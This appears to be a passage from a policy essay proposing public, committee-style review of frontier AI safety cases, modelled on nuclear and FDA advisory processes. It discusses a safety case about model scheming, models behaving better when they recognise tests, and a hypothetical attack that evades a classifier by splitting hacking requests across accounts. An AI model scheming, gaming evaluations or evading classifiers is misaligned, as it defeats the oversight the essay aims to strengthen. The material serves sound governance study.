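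A company can partly separate the people who write the safety argument from those who decide whether to deploy. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company as saying that employees may ask for a summary of the group's recommendation. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments. If it published the group's recommendation before its leaders acted on it, outsiders would have something like an ACRS letter, though from a committee of OpenAI employees.

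One objection is that AI models may be replaced too quickly for this kind of review. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 about 12 weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 about 10 weeks after that. An ACRS review takes about as long, so a committee working at that pace would finish reviewing one model at about the time the next was released.

Buhl and colleagues suggest writing safety cases with a margin for later changes. A case might allow for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt and equip the model, and for a limited amount of extra training. The developer would need a new case only when the changes exceeded those limits. This is sensible for small updates, but it requires predicting improvements, which have often surprised people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) considers it an open question whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology at all.

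**Critics with enough time.** The best evidence on how long a thorough review takes comes from Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerns scheming, or covert misalignment. Google DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need to understand its own situation and hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can. The company's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short.

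Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, looked for ways Google DeepMind's argument could fail and pointed out that severe harm does not always require stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. These cases show that ordinary checks can let through a single very damaging change, which the argument had largely ruled out. They don't refute the argument, because both were accidents and staff might catch a deliberate saboteur sooner.

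The reviewers also noticed that the safety case depends on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which a developer has commercial reasons to add. A model that better understands its situation, for example, is usually more useful. They therefore thought the safety case should have specified what behaviour would invalidate it.

None of these criticisms required secret information, so the review is good evidence that publication lets outsiders find real gaps. But one round took six people about a day a week for three months, and the review appeared more than a year after the model's release. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

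**A duty to answer.** Google DeepMind could comment on a draft of that review but did not have to reply to it. OpenAI replied to the recommendations on gpt-oss, including those it rejected, because it had chosen to ask for them. A duty to answer is probably the easiest of the five conditions to create by law. Congress could require a written answer to a committee's recommendations without giving anyone the power to block a model.

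The lack of a separate decision-maker is much harder to fix. Without one, early publication can still expose a bad argument and embarrass a company that ignores the criticism, but the company can release the model anyway.

### Delay in a race between companies

A review of 20 working days takes four calendar weeks. If Anthropic had paused for that long before releasing Fable 5.1 and again before Fable 5.2, the pauses would have taken up about a third of the interval before the first release and 40 percent of the interval before the second. ACRS reviews take up a far smaller share of licensing time, so AI companies have better grounds to complain than reactor companies do. If only one developer adopted the review, it could also lose customers to its rivals.

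Companies have objected even to giving private evaluators more time. A submission on the EU code in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, argued that giving outside evaluators sufficient time, engineering help and largely unrestricted access would go "far beyond" existing practice. This was probably true, but the code was meant to improve existing practice.

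A rule for all large developers would remove most of the disadvantage to any one company, although foreign competitors might escape the rule. The review could also run alongside other delays. A four-week public review would fit within the period of government access in the US framework, or within the gap between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, so it might have added little or no time in either case.

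Two problems would remain. A safety case that holds up a release is likely to be rushed, so the developer would need to start writing it well before the model was finished. And during the review, the company's staff could keep using the new model, perhaps to build the next one. A longer review would then widen the gap between what the company had and what outsiders knew about, unless the company also had to report on its internal use.

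### Dangerous details, trade secrets and tests

Safety documents can contain information that would help someone make a weapon or get around a safeguard. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers withhold such details but say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. A critic can still dispute a step in the reasoning without knowing, for example, which laboratory procedure the model got right.

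Publishing a safety case before release can improve safety. If a critic finds a hole in the model's safeguards at that stage, the developer can close it before attackers can exploit it. If the critic finds it after release, attackers may exploit it first. They may also be able to exploit it already if an older model on the market has the same weakness, so in that case the critic should first report it privately.

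Trade secrets need a different test, because companies have an incentive to claim too many. OpenAI's plan has exemptions for security, trade secrets and proprietary information, which Khan warns are "broad enough to absorb almost anything." She calls for someone to rule on disputed redactions and for a regulator to hold the full version. Anthropic's plan would have the independent evaluator publish an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered. The FDA gives sponsors more time if they mark everything as releasable, which could also work for AI companies, since time is what they most want.

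METR's review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 shows how a closed session with a public summary might work. METR (2026) received the unredacted report, got answers to more than two dozen questions, assessed the redactions against four criteria, and tried to mark where its conclusions depended on non-public evidence. A committee could do the same after discussing hazardous details in private. The NRC's closed sessions on its July rule produced no comparable account.

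Another worry is that publishing safety tests will help models pass them. A model may behave better if it recognises a test, and METR thought this might have weakened the results for Opus 4.6. Published test questions can also end up in later models' training data. But publishing the questions at release would do almost as much damage as publishing them four weeks earlier, so this is mainly a reason to keep some questions secret. Developers could publish the method, typical examples and results, and let reviewers run the secret questions.

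### Share prices and interested speakers

A critical report on an unreleased model could move the developer's share price, as FDA documents sometimes move the share prices of drug companies. The effect might be small for a company as large as Google, where one model is part of a much bigger business, and larger for a company that depends on its latest model. There seems to be no direct research on this. The FDA's experience suggests that the period before publication is the bigger problem, since unusual options trading occurred while its documents were still confidential. A committee could reduce the risk by publishing everything at a fixed time when markets are closed and barring anyone with early access from trading.

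Public hearings on AI would also attract people with something to gain, as the FDA's do. Speakers might include customers who want the model, rivals who want it delayed, and campaigners who oppose all such releases. People also suspect the motives behind the rules themselves. When Anthropic published its plan, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

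Speakers with a stake in the decision can still be right, and a rival's engineers may be among the few who can spot a technical mistake. The committee should require speakers to declare their interests, which the FDA only encourages, and should judge written arguments by whether they identify a specific flaw. It could also reserve time for independent researchers, who probably have no one to pay for their trip.

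Keeping the committee independent may be harder, because many qualified people have worked for the companies. Khan recommends recusal rules and cooling-off periods for CAISI's staff. Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, so that companies can't choose the most lenient. A committee could select its reviewers the same way.

Finally, criticism may discourage companies from publishing anything. Barrett and colleagues raise this concern about their own review, which lists many faults in a safety case that Google DeepMind had shared voluntarily. A legal duty to publish would solve that problem, though it might lead companies to write more cautiously.

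### Reviewing only novel models

A committee could not and should not hold a hearing on every update. Anthropic's plan would require a system card only if a model is materially more capable in a dangerous area than the developer's earlier models, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model. The committee could use the same test to choose which models get a public review.

Each new model should be compared with the last model the committee reviewed, rather than the last one released. Suppose the threshold is a 20 percent improvement on some measure of hacking ability, and a developer releases three updates that each improve on the previous one by 8 percent. No single update crosses the threshold, but the third is 26 percent better than the last model reviewed.

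As with reactors, someone also has to decide what counts as novel. Developers know their models best but have a reason to call each one a minor update, so the committee should decide. It should base its decision on a short notice that the developer files for every release, and publish its reasons when it declines a review.

### A hypothetical 20-day review

The following schedule is hypothetical. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is better at hacking than any it has released. The developer argues that the model is safe because a classifier blocked 99 percent of harmful requests in tests. A standing committee of nine outside experts will review the argument, but the developer's board will decide whether to release the model.

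| Working day | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer's case | The developer publishes its safety case and marks and explains each cut. The committee receives the full version. |
| 6 | Independent critique | A reviewer with confidential access publishes its main objections and its opinion of the cuts. |
| 1 to 11 | Public comment | Anyone may submit written comments, with their financial interests declared. |
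| 12 to 14 | Published advice | The committee holds an open meeting, with a short closed session on hazardous details, and publishes numbered recommendations on day 14. |
| 15 to 18 | Written reply | The developer accepts or rejects each recommendation and publishes its reasons. |
| 20 | Decision | The board publishes its decision and explains any advice it did not follow. |

Critics would have ten working days to read the developer's case and five to read the independent critique, whereas the FDA gives them two working days for both documents. Suppose a researcher points out on day 5 that every test put the whole job in a single request, but an attacker could split it into harmless-looking pieces and send them from several accounts. The committee finds this persuasive and recommends a new test, in which the developer discovers that its classifier stops only 70 percent of the split jobs.

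The board could postpone the release, limit the hacking features to customers whose identity it has checked, or go ahead regardless. The schedule allows the last option, but the 70 percent figure would already be public, and governments and large customers would have two days to respond before the board decided.

The developer might instead drop the classifier argument and claim that account monitoring makes the model safe. This would be a late change of grounds, like the FDA's on aducanumab. Public comment should therefore reopen for at least five working days after any substantially new argument, even though this would delay the decision.

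The independent critique is the step most likely to fail. One round took Barrett and colleagues about four person-months, or roughly 80 working days. Fitting that between day 1 and day 6 would take about 16 people working full time. Some of Barrett and colleagues' reviewers were new to safety cases, and they had to reconstruct information that Google DeepMind had not supplied. An experienced team might therefore be faster, but it would still be unlikely to finish in a week.

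The practical solution is to give the reviewer a confidential draft about 20 working days before day 1, which would reduce the team to three or four people. The reviewer could also ask for one extension of ten working days if the developer was slow to provide information. Without that right, a developer could weaken the critique by answering questions late.

The schedule also allows only four business days for the written reply, whereas OpenAI asked the gpt-oss reviewers for changes it could make within 14. Four days is enough to explain a decision or run a small test but not to retrain a model, so the developer would have to postpone the release to fix a serious flaw.
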